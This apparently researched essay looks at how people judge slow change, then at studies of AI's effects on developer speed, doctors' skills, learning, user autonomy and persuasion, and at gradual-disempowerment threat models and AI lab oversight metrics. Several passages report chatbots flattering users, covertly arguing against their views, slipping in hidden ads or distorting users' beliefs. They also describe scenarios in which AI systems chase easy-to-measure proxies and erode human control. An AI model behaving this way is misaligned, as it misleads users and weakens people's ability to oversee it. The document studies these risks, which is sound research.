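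How people give their answer also affects their accuracy. Diep's participants judged the direction of change more accurately when they typed their own figure than when they moved a slider between −50% and +50%. The slider may have influenced them by showing a range of possible answers before they had thought of one.

The Queensland results suggest asking fishers about good and poor catches instead of typical ones. Daw's question about when someone last caught a species can also help date its disappearance. If ten retired fishermen fished the same coast until 2005, and nine of them last caught a sawfish between 1978 and 1985, sawfish probably became very rare there around that time.

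Asking a fisherman when he last caught a species can mislead researchers if the species was always rare. A man who catches a sawfish once every ten years on average will often have gone a decade without one, even if their numbers haven't changed. Researchers should also ask how often he used to catch them. If he caught one every month until 1982 and none afterwards, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. They also need to know when he stopped fishing. Even then, the method is better at showing that a species has disappeared than that its numbers have halved.

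Asking people the same questions about the present over the years, as pollsters have done for morality, also removes a constant bias. People who always rate the present 10 points too low will still show the right trend, as long as their standards don't change. But the survey has to start before the decline does.

### Showing slow change as yes-or-no events

Where a record exists, how it is presented may affect how much change people perceive. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton, learned from long-term residents and old newspapers that ice skating on the town's Lake Carnegie had become much less common over the past century. She and her co-authors write in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that this made them wonder whether people would notice warming more easily if they saw it as a series of yes-or-no events.

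*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 700 Americans. Everyone read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two records with equally strong trends.

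Participants then rated the effect of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 7.5 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature graph, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. In a second experiment, 235 people saw real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, and the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who saw the lake charts also thought temperatures had risen more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

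Liu and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the lake chart would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time. That is a useful difference for such a small change in presentation, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal.

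To find out why the lake chart had more effect, the researchers showed each of about 400 more people one of the two displays and asked whether they saw a point where the pattern shifted. SciCommBites reports that 73% of those who saw the lake chart said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake chart group also agreed more about when the shift had happened. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the effect of climate change higher. But the underlying change was gradual, so Liu and colleagues call the sudden shift an "illusion". The chart seems to help people see a real trend partly by giving them a mistaken idea of how it happened.

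The higher ratings may not all come from perceiving more change. Losing a skating tradition is a more obvious harm to a town than a slightly warmer winter, so people may have seen the same amount of warming and judged it to matter more. This wouldn't explain why they also thought temperatures had risen more. Repeating the experiment with a yes-or-no event that nobody cares about would help separate the two explanations.

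It is also unclear whether the lake chart makes people better at detecting change or just more likely to report it. Both displays showed a real trend, so the experiments have the same weakness as a memory test with no new faces. Researchers could show some participants a lake whose chance of freezing had stayed the same for eighty years. If 73% saw a shift in the warming lake and 30% in the stable one, the chart would be a good way to reveal change, but if the figures were 73% and 70%, it would mostly produce false alarms.

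To show a gradual change, a yes-or-no event has to happen in some years and not in others, so that the change affects how often it happens. A lake in a very cold region might freeze every winter through several degrees of warming, and its chart would show no change until the winters were too mild for it to freeze. Dubey, in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, recommends charts of whether a city had a white Christmas, which would have the same problem in a place where snow is almost certain or very rare.

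## Judgments of AI's effects compared with measurements

AI tools are too new for anyone to have decades of records on how they affect people. But researchers can randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI and measure the difference, which they can't do for changes in a river or in the honesty of strangers. In a few of these studies, researchers also asked participants how they thought AI had affected them.

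### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known comparison is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The researchers asked 16 software developers, who had an average of five years' experience with their open-source projects, to list jobs that the projects needed, such as fixing a bug. For each of the 246 jobs, the researchers then decided, usually by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI. The jobs took two hours on average.

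Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten the jobs by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but the jobs had taken 19% longer when they could use AI. Among experts who knew the details of the trial, economics experts predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers themselves reported the times that revealed the slowdown. Their mistake was in comparing those times with how long the jobs would have taken without AI, which they had to guess because nobody does the same job twice. They seem to have based their guesses largely on what they had expected. Their forecast was 43 percentage points away from the measured result, and their final estimate was only 4 points closer. Some people in Golfo Dulce may have made a similar mistake when they credited conservation with an increase in turtles that probably hadn't happened.

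A shifting baseline doesn't explain this error well. The developers did some jobs with AI and others without it during the same months, so they didn't have to remember a distant past.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think AI had sped them up. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of programming or to later tools. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to help with.

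### A second trial with better tools

The 2025 result is now mostly out of date. In August of that year, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

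The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

This could hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten jobs, and AI cuts three of them from twenty hours to two but makes no difference to the other seven. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will find that AI saves no time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long each job had taken.

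A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI reduced task time by about 20% would have been badly wrong in the spring. If the estimate for the returning developers is correct, the same belief was about right by the end of the year, even if the developer never noticed any change. A single test at the end of the year would have made the developer seem good at judging AI's effect.

People reported much larger benefits in a survey that METR (2026) published in May. The median respondent said AI had tripled the speed of their work, which would mean taking 67% less time. Looking back to March 2025, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial covered that period, but it measured speed rather than value and involved different people doing different work, so the respondents may have been right.

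METR's staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew that beliefs and measurements had differed in the first trial. The survey didn't measure anyone's work, so we can't tell whether their answers were more accurate or just more cautious.

Automatic records from programming tools can provide some of the missing measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work. Records from the company Faros AI showed that review times for the same developers had risen steeply. By May 2026, Faros's records covered 22,000 developers and showed that individual gains had lasted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains.

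These developers seem to have been right that they were getting more done. They may have missed the extra work for colleagues who had to check the code, but someone can feel more productive and still know that bugs have increased. The harm may also be smaller than its growth suggests. If a developer's output rises by 20% while bugs rise from one a month to two, bugs have grown five times as fast, but the extra output could still outweigh one more bug a month.

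### Doctors working without AI

Working more slowly with AI needn't do lasting harm, but losing skill might. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence of such a loss, a study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. The study covered 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that helps find polyps, growths that can turn into bowel cancer.

The researchers looked only at examinations that the doctors did without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers didn't choose at random when each clinic introduced AI, so the season or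 a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

The study measured the doctors' performance, not their opinion of it, so it can't show whether they judged it correctly. But they could hardly have noticed the fall from their own results. If the 19 doctors shared the examinations equally, each did about 42 before and 34 afterwards, and found adenomas in about 12 and then 8 of them. With so few examinations, the difference between a doctor's two rates would typically vary by about 10 percentage points by chance. Even if every doctor's underlying rate had fallen by 6 points, about a quarter of them would have seen their own rate rise. A doctor who misses an adenoma also doesn't find out at the time.

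A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
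|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. Some doctors did very few in the last phase.

Individual doctors' results varied much more. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after it, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Chance could explain much of both changes, but the first doctor might have concluded that AI had damaged their skill, and the second that it had taught them a great deal.

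The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian study's margin of error is wide enough to allow for a modest loss among experienced doctors. The Polish clinics were also still using AI routinely when the researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who are used to AI pointing out polyps look less carefully when it's off, and start looking carefully again once they have to work without it all the time.

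### What programmers thought they had learned

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, measured both what people learned and what they thought they had learned. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

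The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, out of a possible 27, than those who had not. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though it is closer to 15% of the available points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in one case.

The results varied with how people used the AI assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning anyway.

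This time, people's impressions agreed with the measurement when the two groups were compared. The programmers without AI reported learning more, and some of those with AI wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. This doesn't show that each person knew how much they had learned.

However, the programmers answered these questions after the quiz. Someone who has just struggled with a quiz on Trio has more reason to doubt their understanding than someone who has just watched their code work. If the researchers had asked before the quiz, the AI users might have thought they had learned more. But both groups found the quiz about equally difficult, so the AI users may have realised for some other reason that they had learned less.

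The AI users also found the coding tasks easier, although they weren't significantly faster. This might help explain the mistake in METR's first trial, if the developers there found the work easier with AI and assumed it was therefore quicker. A future trial could test this by asking developers to rate effort and time separately.

### Conversations that users rated highly

AI could also weaken people's judgment without making them slower or less skilled. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used an automated tool to find conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt values that weren't really theirs, or act against their values. In some, for example, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner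 and seemed to send the AI's answers word for word.

The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

Users give a thumbs-up because they like a response, and they can like it without judging that their independence is intact. Sharma and colleagues also mostly measured the risk of harm rather than harm itself. A user who asks for help with a difficult message may be pleased with the result and no worse off. The ratings therefore don't clearly show that people missed something that was harming them.

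Some users later expressed regret about sending messages that the AI had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". They seem to have recognised a real problem late, but the data could include only people who mentioned their regret to the chatbot. We don't know how many others felt the same, or how many had been harmed and never realised it.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues aren't sure why. Users may have come to rely on AI more, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

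Other research suggests that users' approval is a poor warning signal. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites work from the same year in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did. Users preferred these chatbots to less flattering ones and trusted them more.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a kind of AI influence that people might not notice. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their existing view whenever a certain economic policy came up, without saying that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

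Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The hidden argument may have had so little effect partly because the policy didn't come up often. At the same rate, the effect would reach about 6.5 points in a year, but an eight-week study can't show whether it would keep growing that way.

These results don't show whether participants noticed what the chatbot was doing, so they can't be classed as a hit or a miss. But the average effect was so small that most people who said the chatbot hadn't changed their minds would probably have been right, unless it had pushed some people towards its view and others away from it, so that the changes cancelled out.

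People might also fail to notice hidden advertising. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, say that many participants in their research felt the AI had influenced their decisions. But someone can realise that a chatbot affected what they bought without realising that it was showing them adverts.

Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them may not protect people from being persuaded. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Warning them beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. The data were about 6.5 times as likely if the warning made no difference as if it made one.

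The AI was much less persuasive when the researchers told it to argue without evidence, so participants may have changed their minds because it gave them good reasons, rather than because they were gullible. A warning might do more to protect people from bad arguments.

### Looking for false alarms

If declinism applies to AI, we should expect some people to believe wrongly that AI has already made things worse. Political persuasion is the most promising place to look for this. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why AI is so persuasive in studies but has left no clear evidence of persuasion outside them.

 

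In nearly 20,000 conversations that Tadepalli describes, the best models changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence.

The belief that AI has already swung elections may therefore be a false alarm, but the lack of evidence for it doesn't show that it is false. The small effect of hidden argument in the eight-week trial is relevant, but the trial covered only one policy and one chatbot.

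Claims that AI has made doctors less skilled could also be false alarms in some places. Someone who has read only about the Polish clinics might expect the same loss of skill in Norway, where Pedersen and colleagues didn't find one.

No known study has compared a widespread belief that AI has already caused some harm with a record showing that it hasn't. This may be because researchers have mostly studied cases where they suspected a real loss, as ecologists have with fish. Researchers could start with schools, by asking teachers whether pupils' writing has got worse since AI became common, both in their own classes and nationally. They could also mix up handwritten exam essays from different years and have examiners mark them without knowing the dates. If teachers reported a decline nationally but not in their own classes, and the marks hadn't changed, the result would resemble the polls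 on crime.

### What the studies measured, and for how long

Only two of the main studies compared what people believed about their own performance with a measurement of it, and they gave opposite results.

| Study | What people judged | What researchers measured | Period | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time saved by AI | Time taken | Jobs of about two hours, early 2025 | Miss |
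| Shen and Tamkin | How much they had learned | Quiz scores | About an hour | Hit for group averages |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Nothing | Adenomas found without AI | Three months before and after | Loss only |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Nothing | Polyps found before, during and after AI use | Roughly one to two years per doctor | No loss found |
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether they liked a response | Risk to users' judgment | Single conversations | Unclear |
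| Velez and colleagues | Their opinion of a policy | Change in that opinion | Eight weeks | Unclear |

These periods are all short compared with the decades over which people lose track of changes in fish stocks or misremember how kind others used to be. The developers' mistake shows that people can misjudge AI's effect within months, but not whether they would keep misjudging it for years. They might learn from experience, or they might forget what working without AI was like.

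Longer studies will be difficult if people won't work without AI. METR had this problem in its second trial, and Shen and Tamkin had it even in tasks lasting about an hour. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. They had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a group that followed the rules.

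## Whether people could notice a slow loss of control to AI

Some researchers worry that people could lose the ability to steer their economies, cultures and governments too slowly for studies like these to detect, without any AI system ever seizing power. Nobody can yet test whether people would notice this, but we can ask what they would have to notice and whether the biases that affect judgments of fish, crime and honesty would make it harder to see.

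### What people would lose

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano notes that some goals are much easier to measure than others. It's easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people richer on paper than to give them more control over resources. AI systems can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measure, so he expects them to widen the gap between what is measured and what people want. A police force that uses them to reduce complaints may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. At first, people would notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for people, who would leave them to AI systems that again pursued something easy to measure.

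*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people, even if markets and elections continue. The paper compares such governments with states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

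Living standards don't have to fall at first in either account. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. A worker who judged the change by her pay would think it was going well until quite late. A government might also cut crime and improve public services while voters lost any real say in what the government did.

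A slow loss of control to AI could be harder to detect than a decline in fish stocks. A good record can usually correct a faulty memory, but in Christiano's story the record becomes misleading, because reported crime falls when victims stop reporting. A victimization survey would expose the problem, but it could also become unreliable once the police were judged by its results.

### Noticing and acting

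Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They respond mostly by explaining why coordination could fail. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners use their money to influence politics and public opinion. A manager could understand all this and still replace her staff. Shifting baselines therefore matter for only part of the argument, since people could see the loss clearly and still fail to prevent it.

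Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. There might be populist movements for reform, though he thinks they would be badly aimed. Intellectuals would disagree in good faith, because people would be getting richer for a while, and the forces taking control from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

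Declinism makes a slow loss of control even harder to recognize. Americans have complained of moral decline for decades, so a vague sense of decline would be very weak evidence that people were losing control, even if they were. The public in Christiano's story would be right that things were getting worse, but an observer would have no particular reason to believe them.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that societies would slowly lose control to AI without reflecting on what was happening. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who uses the metaphor of a slowly boiling frog. He says that in both accounts each change reinforces the next and nothing pushes back, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He expects that the mere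 prospect of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody resists, though Christiano's story does include resistance. But Jedlička also points out that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. Customers who wrongly think their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. That weakens the reassurance, because a public that acts on mistaken beliefs could fight an imagined loss of control and overlook a real one.

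Recent events at Anthropic show that people can notice a change without stopping it. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Less than two months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and staff interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic itself was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR finished collecting data in late October, so a slowdown after Amodei's call would have had little time to show.

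### Skill, advice, decisions and votes

"Loss of control" could mean several things, and people would judge each from different information. Nobody has tracked any of these losses for long, so the predictions below rest on how people judge other changes.

Someone who always uses AI for a task gets no feedback on how well she would do it without AI, so she is likely to miss a decline in her own skill. She may also overestimate the decline in everyone else's. If people judge skill as they judge honesty, they will think that people in general have got worse while the people they know have not. An experienced lawyer may then wrongly believe that young lawyers are less skilled than earlier ones were, and not notice that he can no longer draft a contract from scratch.

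Reliance on AI advice grows in small steps that each seem sensible. A man might ask an AI about his mortgage, then about whether to change jobs, and eventually about what to say to his brother. If he compares this month only with the last few, as people seem to do with the weather, he is more likely to miss the change than to exaggerate it. But he may not have lost anything, because taking good advice more often can be an improvement. He might also know exactly how much he relies on AI and be happy with it.

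The public mostly cannot see what share of decisions people still make. Hardly anyone sees how a bank approves loans or how a supermarket chooses its suppliers, so the public will depend on the news and could miss a real loss of control or see one that isn't there. People inside the bank are more likely to miss a real loss, because what they mean by "deciding" can change. A loan officer who used to spend an hour on each application may now approve forty AI recommendations before lunch and still say that she makes the decisions. Counting human signatures would not reveal the change.

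At first, people are more likely to see a loss of political influence that isn't there than to miss a real one. They complained that governments ignored them long before AI, and they can't easily observe their own influence because one vote almost never decides an election. Complaints about a real loss would sound the same as the old ones, so the loss could go unnoticed. Over a lifetime, people become more likely to miss a real loss, because those who had only known elections that changed little would have nothing to compare them with.

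Citizens may also not know what to watch for. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is hard to appreciate how much a state's need for its citizens protects them, because nobody has seen a society where the state doesn't need them. This problem differs from a shifting baseline because people could remember the past perfectly and still not know which part of it had kept them safe.

### Dismissing warnings and dismissing calm

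A programmer with twenty years' experience might say that newcomers no longer understand their own code. A colleague could dismiss this as declinism, replying that old programmers have always said that. If a newcomer then says everything is fine, the older programmer can blame a shifted baseline and reply that the newcomer has no idea what understanding used to mean. Either reply might be correct, but both let people keep their view whatever others report.

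| What someone already believes | If people complain | If people are calm |
|---|---|---|
| People are losing nothing to AI | "People always think things are getting worse" | "They would have noticed a loss" |
| People are losing control to AI | "They can see it happening" | "They've forgotten how things used to be" |

Each row is inconsistent if the person means the dismissal literally. If people would complain just as often whether or not they were losing control, they would also stay calm just as often either way, so someone who dismisses complaints for this reason can't treat calm as evidence that all is well. Likewise, someone who dismisses calm because people would stay calm either way can't treat complaints as evidence of a loss.

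Both replies explain why a person might hold a belief, but neither shows that the belief is false, because someone who would have complained anyway may still be complaining about a real problem.

To make either charge fairly, a critic needs evidence that the bias affects this kind of judgment and is large enough to matter. Suppose senior doctors say that juniors working without AI find 40% fewer polyps than juniors did ten years ago. If the doctors' memories inflate the past as fast as the Queensland fishers' memories of typical catches did, the real fall is still 36%. A memory error of that size could fully explain a reported fall of 6%, but not one of 40%. Nobody knows how fast doctors' memories inflate the past, so a critic who blames declinism should try to find out.

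It also helps if both sides say beforehand what would change their minds. They might agree to give junior doctors the same test, without AI help, now and in five years. The optimist would start to worry if scores fell by 10%, and the pessimist would worry less if they didn't. If neither can name a result that would change their mind, collecting more records won't settle the argument.

### The dispute over democratic decline

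Political scientists are having a similar argument about democracy. Democracy Digest's *Democratic backsliding is real, but hard to measure* describes indices whose average scores have fallen since the early 2010s. The indices rely largely on experts' opinions, such as ratings of an election's fairness on a five-point scale.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked instead at indicators that require less judgment, such as how well ruling parties do in elections, whether rulers have broken term limits, and how many journalists have been killed. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

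Little and Meng consider two explanations for the difference. The experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because they kept hearing that democracy was in trouble. That would be a form of declinism. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss, in which case the experts would be right that democracy had declined.

Researchers at V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), one of the projects that use expert ratings, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that such projects always have to balance covering the whole concept of democracy against the risk of bias. A count of broken term limits, for instance, is hard to dispute, but the count won't change if a president respects the limit and has friends buy up the newspapers. Freedom House, which also rates democracies, covers civil liberties as well as elections. In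 *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), its research director, Gorokhovskaia, disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber could explain the trend in its ratings.

Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, say everyone agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries. The two sides disagree about the global average, which can stay level if some countries get worse and others improve.

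One way to test for bias is to check which countries' ratings fell. If experts had simply become gloomier, they should have marked down stable countries about as much as troubled ones. If leaders had begun using subtler methods, ratings should have fallen mostly in countries where someone can identify those methods. But experts might also be gloomiest about countries that are often in the news, which could produce a similar pattern.

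In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues propose predicting each country's expert-based score from observable facts about the country. If the predicted scores fell along with the experts' scores, the experts' mood couldn't fully explain the decline. This method would still miss a leader whose tactics left those facts unchanged.

The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be especially hard to measure. Elections would continue and politicians would still sign laws, but AI systems would draft the laws and advise the politicians on whether to pass them. Objective indicators could stay level while human influence declined. Experts asked to rate "human influence" might notice the change, but they would read the same alarming articles as everyone else, which could bias their ratings.

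Researchers could also record individual events. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends this approach for seeing how erosion and resistance to it happen in practice. For AI, researchers could log each time a government agency removed the right to have a person review an automated decision, and each time a court restored it. Such events are hard to add up into a single score, as the guide warns, but readers could check every entry, which they can't do with an expert's general impression.

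### How quickly a profession forgets

AI could change a job within five years, and most people who remember the old way may still be at work then. A fast change is also easier to notice than a slow one.

However, a profession can replace its members much faster than a human population does. The table shows the share of a profession's members who joined before a change, under three made-up assumptions.

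| Profession | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays for 30 years, and the size is constant | 83% | 67% |
| 15% leave each year, and newcomers replace them | 44% | 20% |
| 15% leave each year, and the profession also grows by 10% a year | 28% | 8% |

In the last case, only about one person in thirteen would remember the old way after ten years, although nearly everyone who had left might still be alive. The memory would last longer if most of those who left were newcomers.

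Firms might also hire fewer beginners because AI does the work that beginners used to do. The profession's memory would then last longer, but there would be fewer people to pass it on to, and much of it could disappear when the experienced staff retired. In research on its own engineers, Anthropic says that more capable AI raises questions about how to maintain technical expertise and that people may need new approaches to mentorship.

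Even if experienced people are still there, newcomers may not learn from them, as happened with the paddlefish on the Yangtze. Experienced people may also lose the ability to make the comparison themselves. Many developers in METR's second trial no longer wanted to work without AI. After some years, they may remember writing code by hand but not how long it took, which they could easily write down now.

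### Records that do not depend on memory

The most direct way to track a loss of skill would be to test regularly what people can do without AI. A hospital could turn off its polyp-finding software on a few randomly chosen days each month and compare doctors' results on those days over the years. It would have to pool many doctors' results and start before skills had faded. A fall in skill would matter most where people need the skill to check the AI's work. Some losses, like no longer being able to use a slide rule, wouldn't matter to most people.

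Another useful record is how often people overrule AI advice, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to overrule 8% of the AI's recommendations and now overrule 2.4%. They may have stopped paying attention, or the AI may have improved. If the AI has always been wrong about 10% of applications, the officers used to catch 80% of its errors and now catch 24%. But if its error rate has fallen from 10% to 3%, they still catch 80%. The bank could find out by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers catch, as long as it corrects any they miss before a customer is affected.

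Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. But laws can become more complex without AI, so this measure would mean little without figures from earlier years. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have no external reference point for judging how well many of these social systems serve people.

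Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is one of the most detailed published records of who does which work. It covers the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it uses its computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) gives the earlier figure as 1% in March and adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

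| Measure | Figure in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude led | 26% in August | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Research work on which AI and people collaborated | Over 90% in August | It doesn't show how much each contributed |
| Agents' actions that the screening system blocked | About 1 in 47,000 in August | A fall could mean safer agents or weaker screening |
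| AI research computing power that went to safety | About 6% in a week in July | Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work |

If the model overrated its own contribution, the 26% is too high. The rise is more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would have affected the February figure too. But the rise could have been exaggerated if the later work was rated by a newer model that gave higher ratings for the same work.

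Asking staff instead wouldn't necessarily be better. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It would be more convincing if people and models separately rated the same sample of work without knowing when each piece was done.

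A laboratory director may do little of the research herself and still decide what happens, so even a perfect estimate of how much work Claude leads wouldn't show how much control people have lost. The screening figures come closer to measuring control. Reuters reports that the agents' actions led to more than a billion screening decisions in August, or about 370 a second. People could look through the 20,000 or so blocked actions, but they could check only a tiny fraction of the rest, so they have to trust an automatic screen to select the actions that deserve attention. Christiano worries about this kind of dependence.

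Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. METR has already had unusually broad access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the evidence for them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A fixed threshold should protect against a shifting baseline because nobody has to remember what used to seem alarming, though it doesn't help much if people can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

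*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures for AI companies, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, to track whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up as it accelerates. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, almost all the current evidence comes from patchy information that companies choose to release. If a company published these figures only when they looked good, its record could hide a loss of control.

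Records can also lose their baseline when the technology changes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) explains that a year earlier most people used Claude by chatting with it, but many now give it long tasks to carry out. Chat transcripts no longer captured how people used AI, so the company had to change its methods. If researchers have to change methods every year, they may never have a series long enough to show a slow loss of control. They could avoid this problem by using the old and new methods together for several months to learn how much of any change comes from the method.
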